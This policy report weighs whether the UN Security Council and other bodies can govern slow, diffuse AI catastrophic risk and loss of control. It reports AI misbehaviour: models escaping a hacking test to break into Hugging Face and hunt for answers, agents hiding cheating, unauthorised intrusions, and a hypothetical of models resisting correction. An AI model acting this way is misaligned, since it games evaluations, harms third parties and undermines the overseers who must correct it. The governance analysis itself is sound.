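# Which international institution should handle slow, diffuse catastrophic AI risk

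## What diffuse AI risk is and how to judge an institution's claim to it

Diffuse AI risk is the danger of a catastrophe that builds up from many separate uses of artificial intelligence, none of them harmful enough alone to count as the cause. For example, a bank might use a model to decide who gets a loan, a ministry might use one to rank bids for a road contract, and an AI company might use its models to write the code for their successors. Each of these decisions may be sensible, but thousands of them could cause serious harm over ten or twenty years. In particular, people could lose the ability to direct, correct or shut down the AI systems that matter, which is called a loss of control.

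The companies at the centre of the problem are developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Because they sell across borders, an international institution seems the natural place to deal with the consequences. But governments built most international institutions to deal with other governments, and with events that happen on a particular day, such as an invasion or a weapons test. This is why there is a dispute over which of them, if any, should have jurisdiction. Jurisdiction is recognised authority to deal with a matter, and it varies in strength. For example, a body may have authority to study a danger but not to set rules for it or punish those who break them.

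### A sudden event for comparison

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 a group of its models escaped an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model that had taken part and called in outside assessors. Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI by September.

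In the breach, one party's system harmed another party on a known date, which gives an authority most of what it needs to start work. The breach also drew attention, and the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as part of the background to the UN Security Council's meeting on AI that September. Even so, it is unclear who should pay. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US lawmakers and lawyers were considering an anti-hacking statute, consumer-protection rules and new federal laws, and that current law may not give a clear answer.

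Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) has ten entries between July and October, and nearly all name a company. No news agency could compile a timeline like that for diffuse risk, because events such as a regional bank letting a model approve small loans aren't news when they happen, and probably shouldn't be.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) named the two kinds of danger decisive and accumulative in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. An existential risk threatens human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's prospects. On the decisive hypothesis, the threat comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a single superintelligent system that seizes the resources it needs to pursue its own goal. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up and reinforce each other, making societies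 less able to absorb shocks, until an event they would once have survived triggers a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but large in total.

The paper illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040. Faked video and tailored propaganda have ruined public debate. Hackers have used household devices to attack infrastructure, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe official announcements, and governments, too busy at home to help each other, drift into wars. Kasirzadeh attaches no probability to this scenario.

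One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that none of them was as tightly interconnected as today's, and points to Covid-19, which quickly grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence that the world could not recover from one, since the world mostly did recover. This objection matters little for the choice of an institution, because Kasirzadeh also allows for a milder version of the hypothesis in which the outcome is catastrophic but not final, and a catastrophe of that size would be reason enough to make someone responsible for the risk.

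Kasirzadeh responds to another objection, that nobody could track so many small effects, by arguing that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. It also leads Kasirzadeh to recommend different institutions for the two kinds of risk. Decisive risks would come under central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced development and a coordinated emergency response. Accumulative risks would be handled by a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for trouble building up across banks. Kasirzadeh proposes combining the two in tiers. However, the network would still need somebody with the power to act on what its members find.

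### How people could lose influence with nobody taking it

Kasirzadeh's scenario still ends with a sudden event, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that doesn't need one. In this scenario, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that gave them that influence.

They start by asking why economies and governments serve people even as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people deliberately control these systems through votes, strikes, boycotts and consumer choice. The larger part, they think, is that the systems cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because firms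 need their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that need has pushed them towards public schooling and wider political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers who are willing to follow orders. Culture has a cruder safeguard, because ideas that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear with those communities.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply than people, a firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a government that relies on human officials and soldiers fears falling behind a rival that has automated. People can lose influence this way without anyone intending it. As wages become a smaller share of the economy, people matter less as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content, and automated police do not refuse orders. The deliberate controls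 also weaken as institutions depend less on people. A strike, for example, achieves little when the employer does not need the strikers. Elections might continue much as before, while politicians ask a model which laws to pass and how to draft them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't rely on the state to correct the economy, or on voters to correct the state, because influence between these systems runs in whatever direction power lies. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Repairs can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. In mild cases people stay rich but have little say, while in severe cases they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses make more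 profitable use of these resources.

The labour figure can also be used against this argument, since a century of mechanisation left it roughly where it was. The reply is that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to others, whereas AI may be able to do those too. That is a forecast, though a less far-fetched one than it used to be. The argument also draws on the example of states that live on oil revenue and listen less to their citizens. Norway had settled democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on the institutions already in place. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of both Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress alongside the gradual loss of influence. If progress stalled for a decade, people would have time to adapt, and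 if it leapt ahead, the gradual phase would end early.

None of that refutes the argument, and one step in it bears directly on international institutions. Countries that limit what they hand to AI give up economic gains. If others don't set such limits, Kulveit and colleagues warn, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least say. Limits therefore need coordination between countries. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

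### Why authority is hard to assign

Institutions usually decide who is responsible by finding out who caused the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the product of many agents, none of which alone leads to a single defining event. A bank, a ministry and a developer could each truthfully say that the outcome would have been the same without them. Remedies that work for a breach don't work for diffuse risks. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that followed OpenAI's disclosure, would let US officials order a company to disable a model that endangers people or the economy, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident reaches White House; Lawmakers propose emergency kill switch*. With a diffuse risk, it is hard to identify such a model, and disabling one would mostly send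 its customers to another developer.

There is also no clear moment of breach. A test ban works because a test either took place or did not. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring other things instead, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still follow it. These would rise by a point or two a year, quite possibly during an economic boom. Kasirzadeh writes about critical thresholds but leaves others to set them. Without a threshold, a government that wants to delay can always ask for another year of data.

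A treaty creates duties for the states that join it. It normally affects a company only once a government has written those duties into domestic law and enforced them. For an AI developer, the most important government is its home state, the country where it is based and whose law it must follow. Arms-control treaties are easier to apply because the states that sign them also own the missiles. In AI, companies still make many of the important decisions. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, complained that developers largely decide for themselves how to evaluate their models, what level of safety justifies a release and how to disclose incidents. This is an opinion piece, but its description is hard to dispute. To change any of this, an international body has to work through a home state that gains tax revenue and strategic advantage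 from the developer.

### Whether the risk is slow at all

Many of the people closest to the technology would object to the word "slow". In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. That September, NDTV's *Resignations, Slowdown Calls* reported researchers' warnings that artificial general intelligence, broadly a system that can match people across most intellectual work, could arrive in as few as three years. One Anthropic researcher put the odds of human extinction above 10 per cent, and the developers' chief executives called for a slower pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* argues that automated research could compress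 years of progress into months or less, and that once this starts it may be too late to act.

These forecasts are hedged. The signatories speak of a "real risk", and the paper on automated research acknowledges that much remains uncertain. In a survey that Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey is stronger evidence of how widespread the concern is than of timing. President Trump called the alarm a hoax. But a UN scientific panel found that AI is outpacing both science and policy, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), and anyone choosing an institution would be rash to assume they have decades to do it.

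If the warnings are right, the choice of institution changes a good deal. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate and three more to ratify would come too late, and a new agency might too. Authority would have to go to whoever already has power over the developers and can use it within weeks, which means the developers' home states, acting alone or by agreement with each other. Wide membership would matter less, though it is a real drawback that most of the world would have no say in decisions it had to live with. If the warnings are wrong and the process does take decades, the handover could go on without ever causing an emergency that would prompt an emergency body to act. Patient monitoring, common standards and broad membership would then be worth far more.

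A third possibility seems likelier than either, which is that the risk builds slowly and the end comes fast. AI research is one of the jobs that people are handing over to AI. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports OpenAI's figure that its agents put in about three days of work for every day that its human researchers do. Each increase in that ratio comes from an ordinary business decision. Rodriguez explains that a developer that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but once a rival's models do all of their own research, the same pause could set it back by several months' worth of progress. The slow process may therefore set off the fast one. It would also make the fast one harder to stop, since by then switching off the models might mean switching off the banks and ministries that run on them.

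An institution for that kind of risk would need to watch for years and then act within days. Few institutions do both, but central banks routinely supervise lenders and sometimes rescue one over a weekend, using powers that legislators gave them beforehand. For AI, governments would have to agree on emergency powers during the slow years, without the pressure of an emergency.

### The four tests

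Each candidate institution has to pass the same four tests.

An institution's mandate is the set of tasks and subjects that its founding text allows it to take up. If it notices a problem outside that mandate, it can alert the responsible body but cannot handle the problem itself. For the mandate to include diffuse AI risk, the founding text must cover harm that nobody intends and no rule forbids.

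An institution's enforcement power depends on what it can do to those who do not comply, and on whether it can act against companies directly or only against states. Most international bodies can raise a developer's conduct with its government, but only the government can force the developer to change it.

An agenda constraint is a rule or habit that decides which matters an institution discusses, when, and at whose request. A hospital's emergency department treats the sickest patients first, so a man whose blood pressure has crept up for ten years never reaches the front of the queue and may never join it. Diffuse risk is in much the same position at any body that meets to deal with crises.

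A member has a veto if it can block a decision alone, either under a formal rule or because the members act by consensus. If every owner in a block of flats must agree to pay for a new lift, the ground-floor owner, who gains least from it, can block it. The developers' home states have the most to lose from limits on AI, so it matters a great deal whether they have a veto.

The results of these tests can't simply be added up, because even a perfect mandate achieves little if one home state can block every decision. How much each test matters also depends on the kind of jurisdiction at stake. A scientific panel, for example, can study a danger well without the power to punish anyone.

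### The test case

This report applies the same hypothetical example to every institution. Over ten years, companies and ministries in sixty countries hand over decisions about credit, hiring and public contracts to AI models, along with AI research itself. The models come from five developers in two countries. No model release breaks a rule, and no state attacks another.

People hand over decisions in small, ordinary steps. At first a loan officer reads the model's recommendation and sometimes overrules it. Because overruling the model tends to lose money, the bank starts asking for a written reason each time. A few years later loan officers hardly ever overrule it. Procurement officials come to defer to models in the same way. So do the developers' own researchers, who first let models write code and eventually let them choose the experiments. Training also declines. Kulveit and colleagues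 expect this to happen even before automation is complete, because neither firms nor workers will invest in a skill they think a machine will soon take over. By the tenth year, a finance minister who wants people to make these decisions again cannot find enough who know how.

In this example, the two home states have power over the developers but no say in how a foreign ministry awards its contracts. The other governments can regulate their own banks and ministries but have little power over the companies that train the models or the research done inside them. No single government can oversee both the developers and all the banks and ministries involved, which is the best reason to involve an international body.

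The example is also deliberately hard. A real decade would probably include accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which an institution could cite as a reason to act. The example has none, so each institution has to find other grounds for acting in, say, the fourth year, when the bank's profits are up and nobody has complained.

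## The UN Security Council

The Security Council has primary responsibility within the United Nations for international peace and security. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. No other international body can issue orders on peace and security that legally bind every UN member, so people who want binding limits on AI often look to the Council first. However, most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, and either country can veto such an order.

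### How the Council gives an order

The Council's powers come from the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then allows it to order measures short of force. It can tell governments to cut trade, transport and communications with a country or to break off diplomatic relations, and in practice it also tells them to freeze the assets of people and companies it names. If the Council thinks those measures would fail, Article 42 allows military action, which it now authorises willing states to carry out. Under Article 25, all 193 members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, whether or not they had a vote.

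Much of what the Council adopts does not bind states. A resolution that "urges" governments to do something is normally a recommendation. To impose duties on them, the Council usually states that it is acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which includes Articles 39 to 42, and that it "decides" what states shall do.

The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace. It leaves that to the Council, which has applied the term to civil wars, terrorism and an outbreak of disease as well as to wars between states. The Charter doesn't require that anyone intended the harm or broke a rule. The Council therefore does better on the mandate test than its usual focus on war would suggest. It could already lawfully call the slow handover of decisions to AI a threat to the peace, if enough of its members wanted to.

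### How it votes

Under Article 27, the Council can decide procedural matters with any nine of its fifteen votes. Substantive decisions also need nine votes, but any permanent member can veto them by voting against. A permanent member that dislikes a text but doesn't want to block it can abstain, which the Council has never treated as a veto.

The veto does not apply to procedural questions such as whether to hold a meeting, so a permanent member can lose the vote on discussing a subject and still block any action that might follow. On 31 January 2022, Russia tried to prevent a meeting about the troops it had massed near Ukraine, but ten members voted to hold it and only Russia and China voted against. On 25 February, after the invasion had begun, eleven members voted for a resolution deploring it, but Russia vetoed the resolution.

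The veto also covers some decisions that look harmless. At the founding conference in San Francisco, the great powers declared that opening an investigation is a substantive decision, and therefore subject to the veto, because it can lead to enforcement. They also declared that the veto applies to deciding whether a question is procedural. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in votes on settling the dispute peacefully, so a developer's home state can still vote against sanctions to protect it. Even a presidential statement, a non-binding text that the Council issues without a vote, needs the agreement of all fifteen members, so any of the ten elected members can block it too.

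Secretary-General António Guterres said in a May 2026 debate that geopolitical divisions often paralyse the Council, according to the United Nations' *Amid Relentless Conflict, Crisis, UN Remains Beacon of Hope*. The General Assembly can take up a matter after a veto, but it can't issue a binding order in the Council's place.

### Who chooses the subjects

The presidency of the Council passes to a different member each month, in English alphabetical order. The president plans the month's programme and by custom holds a "signature event" on a subject it chooses, often chaired by a minister or head of state. Members can also hold informal meetings under the Arria formula, named after the Venezuelan ambassador who began the practice in 1992, but the Council can't adopt anything at them. Any UN member can ask the Council to look at a situation that might endanger peace.

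Article 99 also allows the Secretary-General to bring to the Council's attention any matter that he or she thinks may threaten international peace and security. Secretaries-general rarely invoke it. Guterres did so on 6 December 2023 over the war in Gaza, and two days later the United States vetoed the ceasefire resolution that followed. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and a successor takes over in January (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Is the Role of the UN Secretary-General?*). The new Secretary-General could invoke Article 99 over AI. That would make headlines and probably lead to a meeting, but the past three years have shown that meetings on AI are easy to get.

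Keeping AI on the agenda is much harder. When the Council sends peacekeepers to a country, it also sets dates for reports and renewals, which bring the country back before the members regardless of their interest. AI has no such schedule. The Council discusses it when a president takes an interest, under the catch-all heading "Maintenance of international peace and security". In autumn 2026 the subject changed every month. France's September meeting dealt with loss of control. On 30 October the Council discussed emerging technologies and maritime security, as Sada El-Balad's *الصين تحذر من مخاطر إساءة استخدام التقنيات الناشئة على الأمن البحري* reported. Latvia, which held the presidency in November, chose technology and conflict resolution, according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026). A risk that grows over ten years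 needs someone to compare each year's figures with the last, which one-day events on different themes don't provide.

### The first AI meetings

Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on AI during its presidency in July 2023, and the United States convened another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Albania and the United Arab Emirates also organised an Arria-formula meeting on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea organised one on safe and trustworthy AI in April 2025.

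South Korea then made a debate on AI its signature event in September 2025. Its president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the debate, and Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed Guterres and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi as the expected briefers. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* gave the purpose as an exchange of views among member states on AI's role in peace and security. It mentioned generative models, weapons and decision-support systems, so the subject of the test case was at least within the debate's scope.

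Britain's speech that day shows how easily a security debate can miss diffuse risk. Britain said the only way forward was resilience, by which it meant learning to use AI tools and embedding them safely in society (UK Government, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, 2025). That is sensible advice for any one ministry, but in the test case every bank and ministry could say it had followed that advice.

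The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* found it ironic that a Council whose permanent membership reflects the world of 1945 was debating technology that changes faster than diplomats can agree. This is a fair complaint about hacking or autonomous weapons, but it matters less for a process that takes a decade. The Council could find the time to respond to such a process, but it lacks a reason to act in one year rather than the next.

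### The meeting of 23 September 2026

According to the Center on International Cooperation, the meeting that France called in September 2026 was the first at which the Council focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database in June.

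France had to explain why the failures of private companies were a matter for a body that deals with war and peace. In the chamber, it argued that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This argument puts AI in the same category as the spread of dangerous weapons, which the Council has dealt with for decades. Barrot also compared the present to the start of the atomic age, when governments had to regulate a technology to get the best from it and avoid the worst, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*.

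Barrot later explained the decision in an essay, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), which relies more on incidents. One was the breach at Hugging Face. In the others, versions of Anthropic's Claude model entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot writes that both developers had already promised to make their models more secure, and that it would be naive to think governments know of every incident. He calls the meeting the first stage of a slow but irreversible international effort to regulate AI.

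Both of these arguments depend on either a weapon or a break-in, and the test case has neither. France presumably chose them because they were the most likely to persuade the Council, and they may have been the only ones that could. An argument about loan officers who have stopped overruling a model would have been much harder to make there.

The Council's rules allow it to invite anyone who can usefully inform it, but it cannot compel them to attend. Sam Altman of OpenAI came in person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke by video. Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* reported beforehand that two Chinese developers were also expected to brief the members. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) later reported that the four invited speakers were the three executives and Bengio, so the Council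 heard from no Chinese developer.

Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, was the harshest speaker. He told the members that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). He rejected the developers' claim that a race leaves them no choice and said they could slow down if they wanted to. He called for the licensing of frontier AI. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

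Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. He asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are, a fast way to report and classify incidents, and secure channels for governments and infrastructure operators to share news of weaknesses. He also argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

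Amodei addressed the question of jurisdiction most directly, saying that some risks are serious enough to be a matter for the Council and not only for ministries of the economy or technology, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to assess models and check that others keep their commitments. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of incidents that matter for global security, according to Xinhua.

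Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, had been the target, worried less about powerful AI than about only a few people or companies controlling it. He wanted developers to share full records of what their agents do, and he wanted wider use of open-source tools. His evidence was that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American models had more restrictions on what they would do.

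These proposals would help a great deal with another incident like the one at Hugging Face. Hardly any would address the test case, in which every model passes its tests and there is no incident to report. Licensing comes closest, since a licence could set conditions on how a model is used, but a regulator would still have to know what to look for. Several speakers named the wider danger. Bengio listed the concentration of power among his three main threats, and Altman said that people must remain at the centre of decision-making about AI. No speaker proposed a way to measure whether people were still at the centre.

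### What the permanent members answered

The United States refused, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. He said that sovereign nations, not a global regulator, would secure a prosperous future, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He was willing to talk, but insisted that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In his view nobody can govern a technology they don't understand, so the Council should help governments share good practice and build their own expertise. He has a point about the Council, which has almost no technical staff and relies on whoever its president invites, but that doesn't settle whether regulation in general should be left to national governments.

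China took the opposite position, at least in public. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based global governance system as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency response measures, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he also accused certain major powers of seeking digital hegemony and said technology giants should submit to legal regulation and public oversight.

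Russia's deputy ambassador agreed with parts of both positions. According to 尚 and 谭, he said that people must keep control of AI but each state should choose its own controls, and that any dialogue should be inclusive, between governments and based on consensus.

Britain was the most sympathetic to the speakers. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the meeting that governments could not "outsource to private companies" their first duty of protecting their people. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that he wanted rigorous testing, government access to what developers are doing, and stronger defences against misuse. He also said that governments must help people adjust to the disruption AI will bring to their lives and work, which was about as near as any permanent member came to discussing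 diffuse risk. He did not propose a resolution, but talked of working towards a single set of global principles and of making AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

The meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, as RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported. Three of the five permanent members would accept nothing binding without their own consent. China and Russia wanted a system based on consensus, which either could block, and the United States wants no system at all. Press coverage mostly presented the United States and China as opposites, but they differ more in tone than on the veto test. Although China has not offered to let itself be outvoted, its public call for standards still has some value because it can be held to that call later.

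Little had changed by 24 November, when Latvia held a debate. Guterres told members that the Council had a special duty to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising peace, and that everyone should worry about power concentrating in a few countries and companies, according to Javan Online's *دبیرکل سازمان ملل متحد درباره خطرات هوش مصنوعی بدون نظارت هشدار داد* (2026). The second concern bears directly on diffuse risk. But most of the debate was about war, and VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026) lists early warning, peacekeeping, drones and the protection of civilians among its themes. Sada El-Balad's *الصين* reported that Fu warned against overextending the concept of national security. He was probably thinking of American restrictions on technology exports, but a government could use the same argument to oppose Council scrutiny of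 bank lending.

### Climate change, Ebola and Covid-19

The Council has faced slow or unusual threats before. Its members first debated climate change in April 2007, at Britain's initiative. On 13 December 2021, they voted on a draft resolution from Ireland and Niger that would have made climate-related security risks a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict. Its main practical request was for a report from the Secretary-General on how climate change affects security, and it contained no sanctions or emissions targets. Well over a hundred countries sponsored it. Twelve members voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. The draft failed because Russia's vote was a veto.

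Russia argued that the draft would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one and give the Council a pretext to involve itself in almost any country's affairs. India said that climate change belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where every state has a say. Both points have some force, even if one disagrees with the vote. If a slow process with effects everywhere counts as a threat to the peace, the Council could take up nearly any subject.

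Resolution 2177 had a very different reception. About 130 countries sponsored it, and the Council adopted it unanimously on 18 September 2014, declaring the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. The Council called on governments to lift travel restrictions that were isolating Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and urged them to send medical staff, field hospitals and supplies. The resolution did not invoke Chapter VII, and its requests were recommendations.

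The obvious difference between the Ebola resolution and the climate draft is speed, since Ebola had already killed more than 2,500 people and cases were multiplying. The three affected countries had also asked for help, whereas the climate draft would have applied to every country, including those that did not want the Council involved. The draft would have given the Council a permanent role, while the Ebola resolution dealt with a single outbreak that would eventually end. Most importantly, no permanent member stood to lose anything from sending doctors to Liberia.

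Covid-19 helps to separate these explanations because it spread faster than Ebola and on a far larger scale. The World Health Organization called it a pandemic on 11 March 2020, but the Council did not adopt resolution 2532, a mild request for a pause in armed conflicts, until 1 July. The death toll rose during those months, and the delay was largely because two permanent members, the United States and China, could not agree on whether to mention the World Health Organization. An emergency seems to help, but the interests of the permanent members seem to matter more.

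Diffuse AI risk resembles climate change in nearly every respect. It would not occur on a single date, it affects all countries, no government has yet asked to be rescued from it, and limits would fall hardest on two permanent members. Its position is worse in one respect, because the United States voted for the 2021 draft resolution on climate change but now opposes any global governance of AI.

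Climate change has, however, entered the Council's work through individual conflicts. In 2017 the Council adopted resolution 2349 on the conflict around Lake Chad, which recognised that climate change was contributing to instability in the region. Members that would not accept climate change as a subject in its own right accepted it as a factor in a particular war. AI could enter the Council's work in the same way. If a government collapsed partly because nobody in it could run the treasury without an AI model, the Council could mention this in its resolution on that country. By then the government would already have collapsed, and the resolution would cover only one country out of sixty.

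### Resolution 1540 and private companies

The Council normally addresses states, while the main actors in AI are companies. It has dealt with a mismatch like this once before. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted that he had passed nuclear weapons technology to other countries. He had used a network of private suppliers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty puts duties on states, so it did not directly bind a businessman selling centrifuge parts. On 28 April that year the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540 under Chapter VII.

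The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws that forbid private groups and individuals from making, acquiring, possessing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also keep account of the materials that go into such weapons, guard them, and check what crosses their borders. Each government reports to a Council committee on what it has done. Countries that lack the lawyers or customs officers to comply can ask others for help.

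A similar resolution could require every state to license developers, inspect their models and record which public decisions AI systems make. Developers would still answer only to national law, but every state would have to have such a law. This would ease the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because developers could not avoid regulation by moving abroad and finance ministries could not object that neighbouring states were exempt.

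The comparison gets weaker in the details. Resolution 1540 bans things that no permanent member wanted private groups to have and leaves the permanent members' own arsenals alone, so it required little of them. Under limits on AI, the developers' home states would lose tax revenue and, as they see it, a strategic lead. The resolution also defines a non-state actor as someone who is not acting under the lawful authority of any state, a definition meant for smugglers and terrorists. A developer with a government licence would arguably fall outside it, so an AI resolution would need a new one. An inspector can count centrifuges, but it is much less clear what counts as possessing too much influence over a country's lending.

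The duty to account for materials is probably a better model than the ban. It applies to lawful businesses, such as a company that handles dangerous pathogens for research, and requires them to keep records without implying any wrongdoing. An AI version could require banks and ministries to record how often a person overrules the model. This modest duty would produce the figures needed to notice the test case.

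Enforcement has been the weak point. The 1540 committee examines reports and arranges assistance, but it can't punish a government that does nothing. Nearly all states have sent in at least one report, but their laws vary widely. The Council could in principle impose sanctions on a state that ignored its duties, though this would require another vote, which any permanent member could veto.

### Whether the Council may legislate

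Several governments objected to resolution 1540 on principle. They argued that the Charter created the Council to deal with particular crises, and that general rules with no end date should come from treaties, which bind only the states that accept them. Pakistan, an elected member at the time, said that fifteen countries were not entitled to legislate for all the others, though it voted in favour. India, which had no seat that year, warned that the Council was upsetting the balance between itself and the General Assembly. The veto strengthens the objection, because the five permanent members have the most say over such a law and can also keep it from constraining them.

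The sponsors replied that terrorists might exploit a gap in the treaties and that negotiating a new treaty would take years. The UN Charter also provides a legal answer, since Article 39 leaves it to the Council to determine what threatens peace, and Article 41 gives examples of measures without limiting the Council to them. The appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted this in 1995, when a defendant claimed that the Council had no power to create the court that was trying him. Under Article 25, which every UN member accepted when it joined, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions.

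This argument is persuasive on legality, and the Council has renewed the 1540 committee several times, most recently until 2032. It is less convincing for AI, because the case for skipping a treaty rested on urgency. If the risk really takes ten or twenty years to build up, there is time to negotiate a treaty. Anyone who wants the Council to legislate therefore has to argue that AI is moving too fast for one, as the developers' own staff have warned.

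### The test case in the Council

Suppose an elected member notices in the fourth year that its officials have almost stopped overruling the models. It waits for its month as president and makes this the subject of its signature event. If a home state objects, nine votes are enough to go ahead. Economists describe how lending and public contracts are changing, two of the five developers send representatives, and the home states reply that each country is free to buy its software from any supplier. The following month the presidency passes to a member with a war on its border, which will probably make that war its priority.

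The elected member might then draft a resolution asking the Secretary-General for a yearly report on how many public decisions AI systems make, roughly what Ireland and Niger asked for on climate. If the home states are the United States and China, as they would be today, either could veto the draft. Both would have reason to, since a report that found a problem would lead to demands for limits. Supporters could try calling the draft procedural, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes. The Council created a fact-finding committee on Laos that way in 1959, over Soviet protests, but the precedent is old and the permanent members would have strong reason to resist its return.

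Sanctions make even less sense here. The Council can name a company and order every government to freeze its assets. But these five developers have broken no rule, and by the fourth year thousands of banks depend on their models, so the order would mostly harm the people it was supposed to protect. The Council also could not use Article 25 to make a bank in one of the sixty countries employ more loan officers. It would have to order that country's government to legislate, and a permanent member could veto that order.

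The Council is more likely to act if the slow process ends in a sudden crisis. It can meet within hours, and it can legislate quickly when the permanent members agree. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Suppose that in the eleventh year the models that now design their own successors begin to resist correction, and that both home states are frightened. If the two states reached an agreement, a resolution could make it binding on all 193 members within days, which no treaty could do. The home states would still have to stop the models, and the finance minister in the test case would still have to find people who remember how to do the work without them.

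## The UN General Assembly, its scientific panel and the International Court of Justice

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, each with one vote and none with a veto, so it is an obvious place to take a subject on which the Security Council is deadlocked. Article 10 of the UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss anything within the Charter's scope, which includes economic and social problems as well as peace, so its mandate covers diffuse AI risk. Important questions, such as recommendations on peace and security, need a two-thirds majority of the members voting, while other questions need a simple majority.

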